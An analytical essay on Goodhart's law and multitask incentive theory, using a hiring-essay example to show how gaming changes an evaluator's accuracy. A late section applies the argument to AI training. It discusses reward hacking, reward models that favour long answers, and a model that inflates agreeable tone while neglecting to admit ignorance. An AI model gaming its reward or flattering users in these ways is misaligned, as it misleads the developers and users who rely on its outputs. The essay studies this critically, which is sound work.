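# How people and AI systems adapt to the criterion that judges them, and what this does to the evaluator's accuracy

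## What it means to adapt to a criterion

People change what they do when a measurement decides whether they get a job, a bonus or a university place. Organisations do the same, and AI systems do so in a looser sense when their training reinforces whatever scores well. This matters to anyone who relies on a test, a formula or a trained model to tell good cases from bad, because users often check such tools before attaching consequences to the results.

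Suppose a consulting firm wants a cheap way to find good analysts. It asks 300 of its staff to spend an hour writing about a client's problem, promises that the results won't affect them, and has two senior colleagues grade the essays. A year later, it compares the grades with supervisors' ratings and finds that the people who wrote better essays mostly turned out to be better analysts. The firm then adds the essay to its hiring process, with a pass mark of 60 out of 100.

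The *evaluator* is the person or system that gives the score. Here it is the two graders with their marking scheme, but it could also be a formula or a trained model. The *criterion* is the measured quantity on which the verdict depends, here the essay grade. The *true goal* is what the user of the evaluator wants, here good analysis year after year, and the criterion is a proxy for it. The *judged population* is the people, organisations or AI outputs that receive the scores. The *stakes* are the consequences of a score for its recipient. There were none in the trial, but afterwards a job depended on the grade.

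### What applicants can do about the essay

Applicants learn that the essay counts. One spends the spring learning to break down a muddled problem and explain it plainly, which is the main work of an analyst. This is *improvement*, effort that raises the score by advancing the true goal. Another had planned to practise running client meetings but writes more essays instead. This is *reallocation*, moving effort from useful work that isn't measured to useful work that is. The firm may end up with a worse analyst even though all of the applicant's effort went into useful work. A third memorises an opening paragraph and a dozen phrases that the graders like. This is *gaming*, which raises the score without advancing the true goal.

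These lines can be hard to draw. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the American psychologist Donald Campbell described a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors more when pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, which most observers thought scandalous. Campbell wrote that people still debated whether it would have been acceptable to tutor pupils on similar items from other tests.

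How much of each response a criterion draws depends partly on its *distortion*, the mismatch between effort's effect on the criterion and its effect on the true goal, and on its *manipulation cost*, the time, effort or money a judged party needs to change a measured feature by a given amount. Memorising phrases takes an evening, far less time than learning to reason about a client's accounts. Economists explain the pull toward measured work with the multitask model, in which a worker divides limited effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them.

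The firm's results can also change even if nobody writes or works differently. Once the advertisement mentions an essay, people who handle clients well but dislike writing may not apply, and people who like writing essays but had never considered consulting may. The graders would then be judging a different group of people from the 300 staff in the trial. This could help the firm if the people who don't apply know they would do the job badly, or hurt it if they are only bad at essays.

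### Accuracy before and after stakes

An evaluator's *static accuracy* is its accuracy on cases produced by parties who were not responding to it. Its *accuracy under stakes* is its accuracy when the parties producing the cases do respond to its verdicts. The firm has measured static accuracy but needs to know accuracy under stakes.

Researchers report either one in several ways. A *correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities follow a straight line. If essay grades and job ratings correlate at 0.5, analysts whose essay grades are one standard deviation above average will, on average, have job ratings half a standard deviation above average.

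The *false positive rate* is the share of bad cases that the evaluator accepts. If 100 unsuitable people apply to a firm and 20 pass, the rate is 20%. The total number who pass also depends on how many unsuitable people apply. If 1,000 apply, 200 pass at the same rate.

*AUC*, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen good case scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

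One of these measures can change while others stay the same. If coaching adds exactly ten points to every essay, the applicants' order, the correlation and the AUC stay the same. But weak applicants who would have scored between 50 and 59 now pass, so the false positive rate goes up until the firm raises its pass mark. If coaching adds twenty points for applicants who can pay for it and none for the rest, and wealth is unrelated to talent, the ranking becomes less accurate. If able applicants gain most from preparing, the ranking can become more accurate.

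### Where the idea comes from

Several authors arrived at versions of this problem in the mid-1970s, and later writers often treat their claims as one.

The management scholar Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975, revised 1995) starts from the premise that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. Universities hope for good teaching but reward publications, so professors put their hours into research. Students need grades more than knowledge, so some buy term papers. One insurance company judged its claims staff by returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were paid too little but not when they were paid too much, and new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr's evidence is a collection of cases chosen because they fit his premise,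 and he did not ask whether the measures still predicted anything once people had adjusted to them.

Campbell stated what he called two pessimistic laws about social indicators: the more that decisions depend on a number, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. He thought his evidence was worth taking seriously but conceded that most of it was anecdotal. One of his better examples is Chicago, where elaborate safeguards protected the vote count and few protected the census, yet people distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census. Campbell explained that jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. He also came close to distinguishing static accuracy from accuracy under stakes. He wrote that achievement tests may be valuable indicators under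 normal teaching aimed at general competence, but lose that value when the scores become the goal of teaching.

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply. They could measure it in several ways, and each bank tended to choose the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that any regularity economists observe "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". One explanation, from a reference book quoted in McIntyre (2000), is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets that the target does not cover. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called his remark a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation and without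 the deeper analysis that Robert Lucas had supplied. He did think it was broader than Lucas's argument in one respect, because authorities that set a target also want to be seen to hit it and may change their own conduct to do so.

The deeper analysis is in Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, published in 1976. Lucas wrote the standard model of the day as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t)),

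where y is the state of the economy, x holds outside influences including policy, e is random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To compare two policies they fed in two different paths for x and left θ alone. Lucas objected that θ reflects the decision rules of households and firms, that those rules depend on what people expect x to do, and that a new policy changes what they expect.

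His discussion of consumption shows how this happens. Households spend a fraction k of the income they regard as permanent. An economist who sees only total income, permanent plus temporary, and relates spending to it will find a slope of

k × Var(permanent) / (Var(permanent) + Var(temporary)).

With k at 0.9 and the two variances equal, the slope is 0.45. This correctly describes the past. But if the government raises everyone's income and everyone knows the raise is permanent, households will spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, not 45.

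Lucas concluded that success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. The forecasters kept refitting their equations as the numbers drifted, which is a sensible way to forecast the next quarter but reveals little about the effects of a policy change. Similarly, an employer who recalibrates an essay test every year might keep it accurate without learning anything about what would happen if the salary on offer doubled.

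The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Goodhart credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who published it in a 1997 article on audit in British universities. According to McIntyre, she was following Keith Hoskin, who had written on accountability the year before. The popular version extends the idea from monetary statistics to measures of any kind and drops Goodhart's "tend to". Unlike the popular version, Lucas's argument implies only that the relationship may change when policy does, not that it must get worse, so it allows for the case in which able applicants gain most from preparing. Economists were already merging Goodhart's and Lucas's ideas by 1987, when a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *The Australian Demand Function for Money*, described Goodhart's law as the form Lucas's insights take in monetary matters.

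### Adaptation and mere selection

Some of what people call Goodhart's law involves no adaptation. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the relationship between a proxy and a goal can collapse when somebody optimises the proxy. Two of them require only that an evaluator select whatever scores above a pass mark.

In the *regressional* variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, M = G + noise, so selecting for high M also selects for lucky noise. If the correlation is 0.5, an applicant whose essay is two standard deviations above average will probably be only one standard deviation above average as an analyst. The highest scorer is still the best bet, but the firm will be disappointed even though nobody coached, crammed or cheated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to deal with, because the user can apply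 Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score.

Selection can also make a working test look broken. If grades and job performance follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, and the firm hires the tenth of applicants with the highest grades, the correlation among those hired is only about 0.23, because their grades vary much less than those of all applicants. A manager who checked the test on recent hires might well blame coaching for the drop.

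The harm noise does depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. When very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Choosing the highest score then gives a worse result than choosing a merely high one, again without those being judged changing their behaviour.

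The *extremal* variant arises when selection reaches cases unlike any used to check the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. For the firm, the best of 5,000 essays might come from a professional columnist, and the trial on 300 analysts included no columnists.

The *causal* variant arises only when the user of the measure intervenes. If the firm noticed that good essayists make good analysts and sent all its staff on an essay-writing course, their essay grades would rise, but their analysis might not improve, because both had depended on a talent for reasoning that the course did not change.

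The *adversarial* variant is the only one in which other agents with their own goals respond to the measure, and most of the adaptation by applicants belongs here. Manheim and Garrabrant model incentives as adding the measure to the agent's own goal. The agent then looks for another cause of a high score that did not vary, or that nobody observed, when the user studied the relationship. Memorised phrases are one such cause. None of the 300 staff had any reason to memorise phrases, so the trial data do not show how memorising affects a grade, and a larger trial of the same kind would not have shown it either.

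Agents can also exploit noise. An applicant who is allowed to sit a test five times and submit the best grade can deliberately use regressional error to score higher. Training an AI system against a fixed scoring model can have a similar effect unintentionally. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a scoring model might learn to favour long answers because length happened to go with quality. Optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better.

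*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about and that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use. Both complaints seem fair. The adversarial category groups cramming with fraud, and the scheme has no category for improvement that leaves accuracy intact, because Manheim and Garrabrant define all their effects as a collapse of the relationship. The scheme does, however, do a good job of separating errors that come from choosing top scorers from errors that come from people's responses.

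That separation casts some doubt on Goodhart's observation. He found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures of money that central banks had chosen as targets. The banks had picked the measures with the best record so far, and the best record is usually partly luck, so some of the extra decline would have happened even if the banks had not targeted them. Leaderboards for AI systems raise the same difficulty. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) studied ten systems from a public ranking of programs that answer questions and explain their answers. The automatic scores correlated poorly with human ratings of quality, and they became less informative as developers used them more. Developers may have tuned their systems to the score, or the top places may have gone to systems whose errors happened to suit it, and probably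 both.

Because the firm kept its trial data, it can compare the job ratings of staff who scored between 80 and 90 in the trial with those of new hires who scored in that range when a job depended on it. Picking top scorers cannot by itself produce a gap between the two groups, since their scores are the same. If the new hires do worse, and the job and the ratings have not changed, then either applicants have changed how they prepare or different people are applying, but the firm cannot tell which from this comparison.

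## Why effort moves toward what is measured

Suppose the consulting firm wants to pay its new analysts partly by results. Senior staff can grade the reports that analysts write, but nobody has found a good way to grade how they treat clients. A bonus for good reports should improve the reports, but it may also lead analysts to hold shorter client meetings.

Economists long analysed performance pay mostly as if every job consisted of a single task. In those models, stronger incentives produce more work, and their main drawback is that results depend partly on luck, so workers want compensation for the risk. The models predicted far more performance pay than firms used. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explained much of the gap by giving the worker several tasks, so that pay affects which tasks the worker spends effort on as well as how hard they work.

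### A worker with two tasks

The model has an employer and a worker, and runs as follows.

1. The worker decides how much effort to put into each task, say t₁ into reports and t₂ into clients. This costs the worker C(t₁, t₂), a personal cost in time and fatigue that depends on both efforts together.
2. The efforts are worth B(t₁, t₂) to the employer, who cannot write them into a contract directly.
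3. The employer sees a noisy signal of each effort, x = t + error. The errors follow a normal distribution with variance σ². A task that nobody can measure has a signal with infinite variance.
4. Pay is a fixed sum plus α₁ for each unit of the first signal and α₂ for each unit of the second.
5. The worker dislikes risk, to a degree r. A bonus at rate α₁ is worth ½·r·α₁²·σ₁² less to the worker than a certain sum with the same average.

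Subscripts on B and C denote rates of change as effort changes. B₁ is the extra benefit from a little more effort on reports, and C₁ is the extra, or marginal, cost. C₁₁ is how fast C₁ rises as the worker puts more effort into reports, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other.

The worker adds effort to each task until the burden of one more unit equals the bonus for it, so C₁ = α₁ and C₂ = α₂. If nobody can measure client work, α₂ is zero, and analysts look after clients only up to the point where doing more would be a burden. The model therefore works only if people do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume that a worker may enjoy working up to some limit, and that teachers teach some higher-order thinking even when no pay depends on it.

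The employer and worker together gain B − C − ½·r·α₁²·σ₁², and the fixed part of the wage only divides this surplus between them. The rate that makes it largest is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the firm raises α₁ just enough to get one more unit of effort on reports. Client work still pays nothing, so analysts change their effort on it by −C₁₂/C₂₂ to keep C₂ at zero. The numerator is the firm's gain of B₁ on reports minus its loss of B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ on clients. The bracket in the denominator is the rise in α₁ needed to get the extra unit. It is a little smaller than C₁₁ because the change in client work makes report writing easier. The factor r·σ₁² reflects the extra pay analysts need for being exposed to more luck in grading.

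When C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are *substitutes*, so an analyst who has spent the day on a report finds a client meeting more tiring. When it is negative, they are *complements*, as they might be if meeting clients made the reports easier to write. With B₁ = 10, B₂ = 8, C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and r·σ₁² = 1, the best bonus rate is 5 if the tasks don't interact, as in a model with one task. The rate drops to 3.4 if C₁₂ is 0.5. It rises to 8 if C₁₂ is −0.5, because improving the reports now also leads the analyst to do more client work.

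If client work is worth 24 instead of 8 and C₁₂ is back at 0.5, the numerator is 10 − 12 and the formula gives a negative bonus rate, even though the firm wants good reports. A negative rate is impractical, since an analyst who earned less for better reports could simply write worse ones. The firm's best practical choice is to pay no bonus. This would be true even if the graders never made a mistake, because perfect grading would remove the noise term from the denominator but wouldn't stop a bonus from drawing effort away from client work.

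The noise term also has the weakest evidence of any part of the formula. The standard test is whether firms use less incentive pay where results are more uncertain, and *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) finds little support for this prediction in empirical research. The argument about substitutes doesn't depend on the noise term, because setting r to zero leaves the numerator unchanged.

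### When a fixed wage is best

In an extreme case, workers care only about their total effort, not how they divide it between tasks, which makes the tasks perfect substitutes. Any bonus on reports, however small, then leads them to shift all their effort from clients to reports.

Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with home renovation. Delays are common and can be very disruptive, yet homeowners seldom offer a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often include one. They assume that a contractor divides attention between speed, which the homeowner can measure, and things like courtesy, care over detail and helpful advice, which the homeowner can't. They also assume that a job done with no care is worth nothing. Under a fixed fee, the contractor willingly works a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the homeowner can ask for a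 sensible mix. With a bonus for speed, all the attention goes to speed and the job is worthless. With a penalty for speed, the contractor neglects speed and also works fewer hours. The fixed fee is therefore the best of the three, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

This result depends on strong assumptions. Few contractors are wholly indifferent between hurrying and working carefully, and most rushed jobs are worth something. Under less extreme assumptions, the best bonus is usually small rather than zero. The explanation for commercial contracts is more convincing. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so they risk less by rewarding speed.

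The same reasoning applies to paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics had argued that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test, and that a fixed salary would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if teachers respond strongly to money. Whether the critics are right depends on C₁₂, which Holmstrom and Milgrom had no measurement of for teachers.

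Their evidence comes from the contracts that firms choose. Studies of the American electronics industry found that companies tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure. In fast food, the big chains owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept what remained, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit. The restaurants were otherwise much alike. In the model, strong rewards for current sales are safe for a franchisee, who owns the business and so has a reason to protect its long-term value. A manager with the same rewards might let the restaurant run down.

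These patterns fit the theory, but they don't show anyone moving effort from one task to another, and firms may have had other reasons for their contracts. Prendergast (1999), reviewing the literature on incentives, drew the general prediction that explicit performance pay should be absent from complex jobs, where workers have many ways to shift their effort. Later experiments on workers and teachers tested whether people do shift their effort.

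Besides adjusting pay, a firm can split the job, giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person with a large bonus and the rest to another on a salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that this can be worthwhile even if the two people are identical. The firm can also make competing activities less attractive. An employer who can't measure a clerk's main work has more reason to forbid private business in office hours than one who pays a salesperson by commission.

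### When the measure rewards the wrong actions

Analysts in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model neglect clients because report writing uses up their energy. The economist George Baker focused on the measure itself in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), which considers workers who know more about each case than their employer does. If effort raises the measure most in cases where it is not most useful to the employer, workers still put their effort there. An analyst paid a bonus for long reports would work hardest on the reports that are easiest to lengthen, which may not be the ones clients most need. The best incentives for the employer to offer are then weaker than a one-task model suggests.

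*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) reduces the quality of a performance measure to two properties, distortion and risk. The basic model leaves risk out. A worker chooses a level for each action, written as a list a = (a₁, a₂, …). The actions' value to the employer is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …, where f lists the true worth of each action. The measured score is g·a, where g lists each action's effect on the score. The worker's cost is ½(a₁² + a₂² + …).

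If the employer pays b per point, the worker chooses a = b·g. The pay rate decides how much the worker does, and the measure decides in what proportions. No change in the rate can correct the mix. Total surplus is value minus cost, and the rate that makes it largest is

b = (f·g) / (g·g), which gives a surplus of (f·g)² / (2·g·g).

Suppose an analyst can do three things: analysis for a report, helping clients, and padding the report with phrases that graders like. Let their worth to the firm be f = (3, 4, 0), so padding is pure gaming. If the firm could specify how much of each the analyst does, it would ask for (3, 4, 0). It can't, so it pays for the report grade. The table compares a grade that only analysis can raise with one that padding raises twice as fast as analysis does.

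| Effect of each action on the grade | Pay rate | Actions chosen | Grade | Value | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm specifies actions directly | none | (3, 4, 0) | – | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 3 (best) | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| (1, 0, 2) | 0.6 (best) | (0.6, 0, 1.2) | 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (1, 0, 2) | 3 (unchanged) | (3, 0, 6) | 15 | 9 | 22.5 | −13.5 |

The last row shows what happens if analysts discover padding and the firm changes nothing. Grades rise from 3 to 15 and bonus payments from 9 to 45, but the value of the work stays the same. Analysts now spend most of their effort on useless padding, and the total cost is two and a half times the value produced. A firm that looked only at the grades would conclude that the scheme was working very well.

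Cutting the rate to 0.6 limits the damage but also gives up most of the useful analysis. The average grade returns to 3, its level before anybody padded, but the work is worth 1.8 instead of 9. The firm can't use the grade to distinguish these two situations.

These figures assume that padding is as hard to produce as analysis. If each unit of padding is k times as hard, the best rate becomes 3/(1 + 4/k) and the surplus 4.5/(1 + 4/k). At k = 4, the rate is 1.5 and the surplus 2.25. At k = 0.1, when padding is very easy, the rate is about 0.07 and the surplus about 0.11, so the bonus is hardly worth having. The difficulty of gaming the measure therefore matters as much as the marking scheme, and a measure can become useless because gaming gets easier, even if nobody changes how they grade.

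No effort is reallocated in this example, because doing more analysis doesn't make it harder for the analyst to help clients. Clients get no help because nothing rewards it, and they would get none without the bonus either. Reallocation requires the interaction between tasks that C₁₂ describes. Adding client work to the measure addresses both kinds of loss, but making padding harder would not restore client work that report writing has crowded out.

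### Putting a number on distortion

Several economists have tried to summarise distortion in one number. In 1994, Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie proposed (f₁g₂ − f₂g₁)² for two tasks, where f₁ and f₂ are the tasks' weights in the true goal and g₁ and g₂ are their weights in the measure. The result is zero when the measure weights the tasks in the same proportion as the goal does. If f = (3, 4) and g = (1, 0), so that the measure ignores the second task, it is 16.

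*On the Prudence of Rewarding A While Hoping For B* (Schnedler, 2003) showed that the index depends on the scale of the grades. If the firm doubles all its grades, g becomes (2, 0) and the index rises to 64, although the firm could halve the bonus per point and get the same behaviour. Baker instead used the cosine of the angle between f and g, which doesn't depend on scale. The cosine still depends on the measure's direction, so a count of errors gets a negative value and looks worse than a count of correct answers, even though an employer can just as well pay for a low count.

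Squaring the cosine solves this. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) showed that the squared cosine is the share of the best possible surplus that a measure can deliver, if the worker doesn't mind risk and the tasks have separate and equal costs. For the grade that only analysis can raise, the squared cosine is 0.36, so the measure delivers 36% of the best possible 12.5, which is the 4.5 in the table. When padding can also raise the grade, the squared cosine falls to 0.072 and the surplus to 0.9. If the worker is risk-averse, the surplus is also multiplied by (g·g)/(g·g + rσ²), which depends on how strongly effort moves the score compared with luck.

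Schnedler showed that when workers dislike risk and some tasks cost more than others, an employer can do better with a measure that doesn't weight tasks as the true goal does. Risk makes the employer keep bonuses low, so workers do less of everything than would be ideal. At that lower level, a measure that favors the less costly task can produce more value for the same cost. Suppose two tasks are equally valuable, one costs twice as much as the other, and the measure's signal-to-noise ratio is 2 with r = 1. Among measures with that ratio, the best one gives the costlier task only two-thirds of the weight of the other. Schnedler's title reverses Kerr's complaint about rewarding A while hoping for B. He noted that the tilt toward less costly tasks comes from the particular shapes of the cost and benefit functions, and that other shapes could tilt the best measure another way.

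Budde disagreed about where the benefit comes from. He argued that a proper measure of risk has to account for how burdensome effort is to the worker. Once it does, the faithful measure still has the lowest distortion, and the tilted one's benefit comes from its lower risk. An employer would choose the same measure on either account. Budde cares about how close the worker's actions come to the ideal ones, and he treats comparing f with g as only a shortcut to assessing that.

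### When the theory predicts no harm

In these models, a bonus on one task does no damage if the tasks are complements. Budde gives an example with two actions, only one of which has direct value, where doing either makes the other easier. The action without direct value might be keeping a tidy archive, which is of no use to clients but helps in writing reports. A measure that weights the two actions equally achieves three-quarters of the best possible surplus, compared with half if neither action made the other easier. If the worker dislikes risk enough, this measure even does better than one that counts only the valuable action, although the two measures have the same signal-to-noise ratio in the ordinary sense.

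A bonus also adds less when workers already care about the firm's results. Suppose the analysts in the table care half as much about those results as the firm does. With no bonus they choose (1.5, 2, 0), which gives a surplus of about 9.4, ten times what the best bonus could achieve with indifferent analysts and the padded grade. The best bonus rate is now 0.3, and it adds only about 0.2 to the surplus. A rate of 3 would still lower the surplus to about −8.6. In this calculation, commitment keeps the analysts doing unmeasured work, but it does not stop them from padding when the reward for it is large. The calculation also assumes that the bonus does not affect their commitment. If a bonus weakened it, the firm would lose much more than calculated here.

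The easiest case is a measure that matches the goal. If g is a multiple of f, the measure responds to each kind of work in proportion to its worth, and even a single number can do this. If workers also don't mind risk, the employer can set a rate that produces the ideal actions and captures the whole surplus, so pressure does no harm.

The models assume that workers know exactly how their actions affect the score, and that the employer knows the costs and benefits well enough to work out the best rate. Real employers have to guess, and a wrong guess may matter a good deal. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, studied a manager who oversees several projects and found that the best incentive schemes are generally "fragile", meaning that small changes in conditions can upset them. They also found a different kind of misallocation, in which effort is too concentrated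 and the manager takes too little risk.

The models also assume that pay rises in a straight line with measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom justified this for a worker who adjusts effort continuously and sees results as they come in, and they thought it best suited to piece rates and commissions over a month, a quarter or a year. With a pass mark, by contrast, an applicant who is confident of scoring 75 on the firm's hiring essay gains nothing from another point, while one who expects 58 has a strong reason to learn some phrases. The models don't cover who applies for the job, and they measure surplus rather than accuracy.

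### The same argument for AI training

An AI system receives no wage, but its training can have a similar structure. Developers often use a *reward model*, a trained model that scores another model's outputs, and adjust the system so that outputs with high scores become more likely. Their term for high scores obtained without doing what they wanted is *reward hacking*. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, used Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument to claim that some of this is inevitable. They began with four axioms:

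- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity. Call their number N.
- The evaluation compresses these into fewer dimensions, K.
- Training works, in the sense that the system's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The system has limited resources, such as computation, to divide among the dimensions.

They then described the trained system as if it maximised a weighted sum of the quality of each dimension. Dimension i has a true worth wᵢ and, if the evaluation covers it, a weight rᵢ in the evaluation. Its effective weight in the sum is λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if it is covered and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it isn't. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation rather than the true goal drives behaviour. Each dimension's quality depends only on the effort it receives, with diminishing returns.

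Such a system never puts more than the ideal effort into an uncovered dimension, and it puts in less than the ideal when every dimension gets some effort (Proposition 1). Its overall allocation differs from the ideal one, and its output is worth less. The proof is that total effort is fixed and uncovered dimensions keep only a fraction 1 − λ of their true weight, while covered ones keep more, so effort shifts toward the covered ones.

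This is correct given the weighted sum, but it doesn't follow from the axioms alone, because they also allow an evaluation that gives a single overall score equal to the output's true value. That score has one dimension and the output has many, so K is less than N, but training on it would cause no distortion. This is Baker's case of a measure that matches the goal. Wang and Huang object that a single overall score lets training push in only one direction, but nothing is lost if that direction is right. A perfect score is unlikely in practice, so some distortion is likely, but the amount depends on the particular reward model and can't be determined by counting dimensions.

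The proposition also compares the system with an ideal, not with the same system before training, so it leaves open whether training makes the uncovered dimensions better or worse. In the model, effort on one dimension always reduces the effort left for another, which makes the dimensions substitutes. Wang and Huang accept that work on a covered dimension may improve an uncovered one, as careful reasoning may improve both accuracy and coherence, and that this would weaken the effect.

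Wang and Huang also define a *distortion index*, Dᵢ, as a dimension's effective weight divided by its true weight. They claim in Corollary 1 that, for dimensions that turn effort into quality in the same way, a higher index means more effort, and that the system puts too much effort into a dimension exactly when its index is above 1. They suggest computing the index before deployment to predict where a system will go wrong, which is possible because developers can inspect a reward model, unlike a human boss's judgement.

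At the allocation that is best for the system, effective weight times marginal return has the same value, μ*, for every dimension. Effort therefore follows the effective weight, Dᵢ·wᵢ, and ranking dimensions by Dᵢ alone works only if their true weights, wᵢ, are equal. At the ideal allocation, true weight times marginal return has the same value, μ⁰, for every dimension. Dividing the first condition by the second shows that the system overinvests in dimension i when Dᵢ is greater than μ*/μ⁰. The budget multipliers μ* and μ⁰ are the value of one more unit of resources in each problem, and their ratio need not be 1.

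A small example disproves both claims. Suppose λ is ½, quality is the square root of effort, and the system has 168 units of effort to divide among three dimensions of an answer.

| Dimension | True weight | Evaluation weight | Index D | Ideal effort | Actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 3 | 0.8 | 100 | 112 |
| Agreeable tone | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 28 |
| Admitting what it doesn't know | 4 | not covered | 0.5 | 64 | 28 |

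Tone has the highest index but receives a quarter of the effort that accuracy does. Accuracy has an index of 0.8. According to the corollary, an index below 1 means too little effort, but accuracy gets too much because its index is above the ratio of the multipliers, which is about 0.76 here. The system neglects to admit ignorance and spends the freed effort elsewhere. Distortion can be fairly small even when it is certain. Here, the total value of the answer falls from 84 to about 79, a loss of roughly 6%.

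In this example, the index correctly ranks the dimensions by the ratio of actual to ideal effort, which is 7 for tone, 1.12 for accuracy and 0.44 for admitting ignorance. A developer could therefore use it to find the most inflated quality. But deciding whether a dimension gets too much effort in absolute terms requires knowing how effort turns into quality, which inspecting the reward model doesn't reveal.

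Wang and Huang add a fifth axiom for AI systems that use tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so do many pairs of tools, because the system has to combine them properly. The number of dimensions therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If resources for evaluation grow more slowly than the number of dimensions, the share of dimensions that evaluation covers shrinks toward zero, and they conclude that reward hacking gets worse without bound.

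The assumptions imply the shrinking share but not the conclusion about hacking. If an evaluation covered nothing, every effective weight would be the same fraction of its true weight, and the allocation would be ideal, much like that of the contractor on a fixed fee. Suppose all dimensions have a true weight of 1, covered ones have an evaluation weight of 3, and λ and the square root are as before. In this example, partial coverage does the most harm. The system loses about 6% of the possible value when the evaluation covers 80% of dimensions, 20% when it covers 20%, and 4% when it covers 1%.

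Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they propose giving the same base model more and more tools and measuring quality on dimensions outside the evaluation, which would be a good test. Judging by the figures above, the result would probably depend on how much the evaluation covered at the start.

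## What theory says about accuracy once stakes attach

The multitask models show how pay changes the work people do and the value of that work. An employer with a hiring test needs to know whether the score still separates good candidates from bad ones, which these models don't show. Whether it does depends more on how much gaming varies between candidates than on how much they game the test overall.

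### One essay test, three responses

Suppose an applicant's essay grade is quality plus luck, x = q + e. Across applicants, quality has a variance of 1, and luck has a variance of 0.25 and is unrelated to quality. Grades then have a variance of 1.25, and their correlation with quality is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. The consulting firm would find this correlation in a trial where the grades had no consequences.

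Once a job depends on the grade, each applicant adds g points by gaming. The covariance between grade and quality is now 1 + Cov(q, g), and the correlation becomes

(1 + Cov(q, g)) / √(1.25 + Var(g) + 2·Cov(q, g)).

The average amount of gaming doesn't appear in this formula, so if everyone adds exactly one point, the correlation stays at 0.89. But with a fixed pass mark one point above the old average grade, the share who pass rises from 19% to 50%. If applicants of above-average quality count as suitable, the false positive rate rises from under 1% to about 15%. To correct the pass mark, the firm would have to know how much people have added.

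If the amounts applicants add to their grades have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to quality, the correlation between grade and quality falls to 1/√2.25, or 0.67. If better applicants add more, each raising their grade by half of their own quality, the correlation rises to 1.5/√2.5, or 0.95.

The firm couldn't tell from the grades whether their accuracy had fallen or risen, because their variance roughly doubles in both cases. It rises to 2.25 when gaming is unrelated to quality and to 2.5 when the best applicants do most of the gaming.

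Real cases probably lie in between. If gaming has a standard deviation of 1 and correlates at 0.5 with quality, the grade's correlation with quality is 0.83, still lower than in the trial. For the test to become more accurate than it was in the trial, gaming would have to correlate with quality at more than about 0.72, or about 0.58 if gaming's standard deviation is 0.5. If the weakest applicants game most, each closing half the gap to the average, the grade's correlation with quality falls to 0.71.

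### Why gaming can hide quality or reveal it

The fall to 0.67 is an example of what economists call muddled information. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, modelled people who differ in their natural action, meaning what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, meaning how easily they can do more. As the stakes rise, or the score becomes easier to manipulate, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. In the example, the essay grade is uncorrelated with gaming ability before the job depends on the grade. Afterwards, its correlation with gaming ability is 0.67, the same as its correlation with quality.

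Frankel and Kartik also found that showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the observers who could already see them. If other consulting firms began to ask for the same essay grade, applicants would have more reason to memorise phrases, and the first firm's test could get worse even though the firm had changed nothing.

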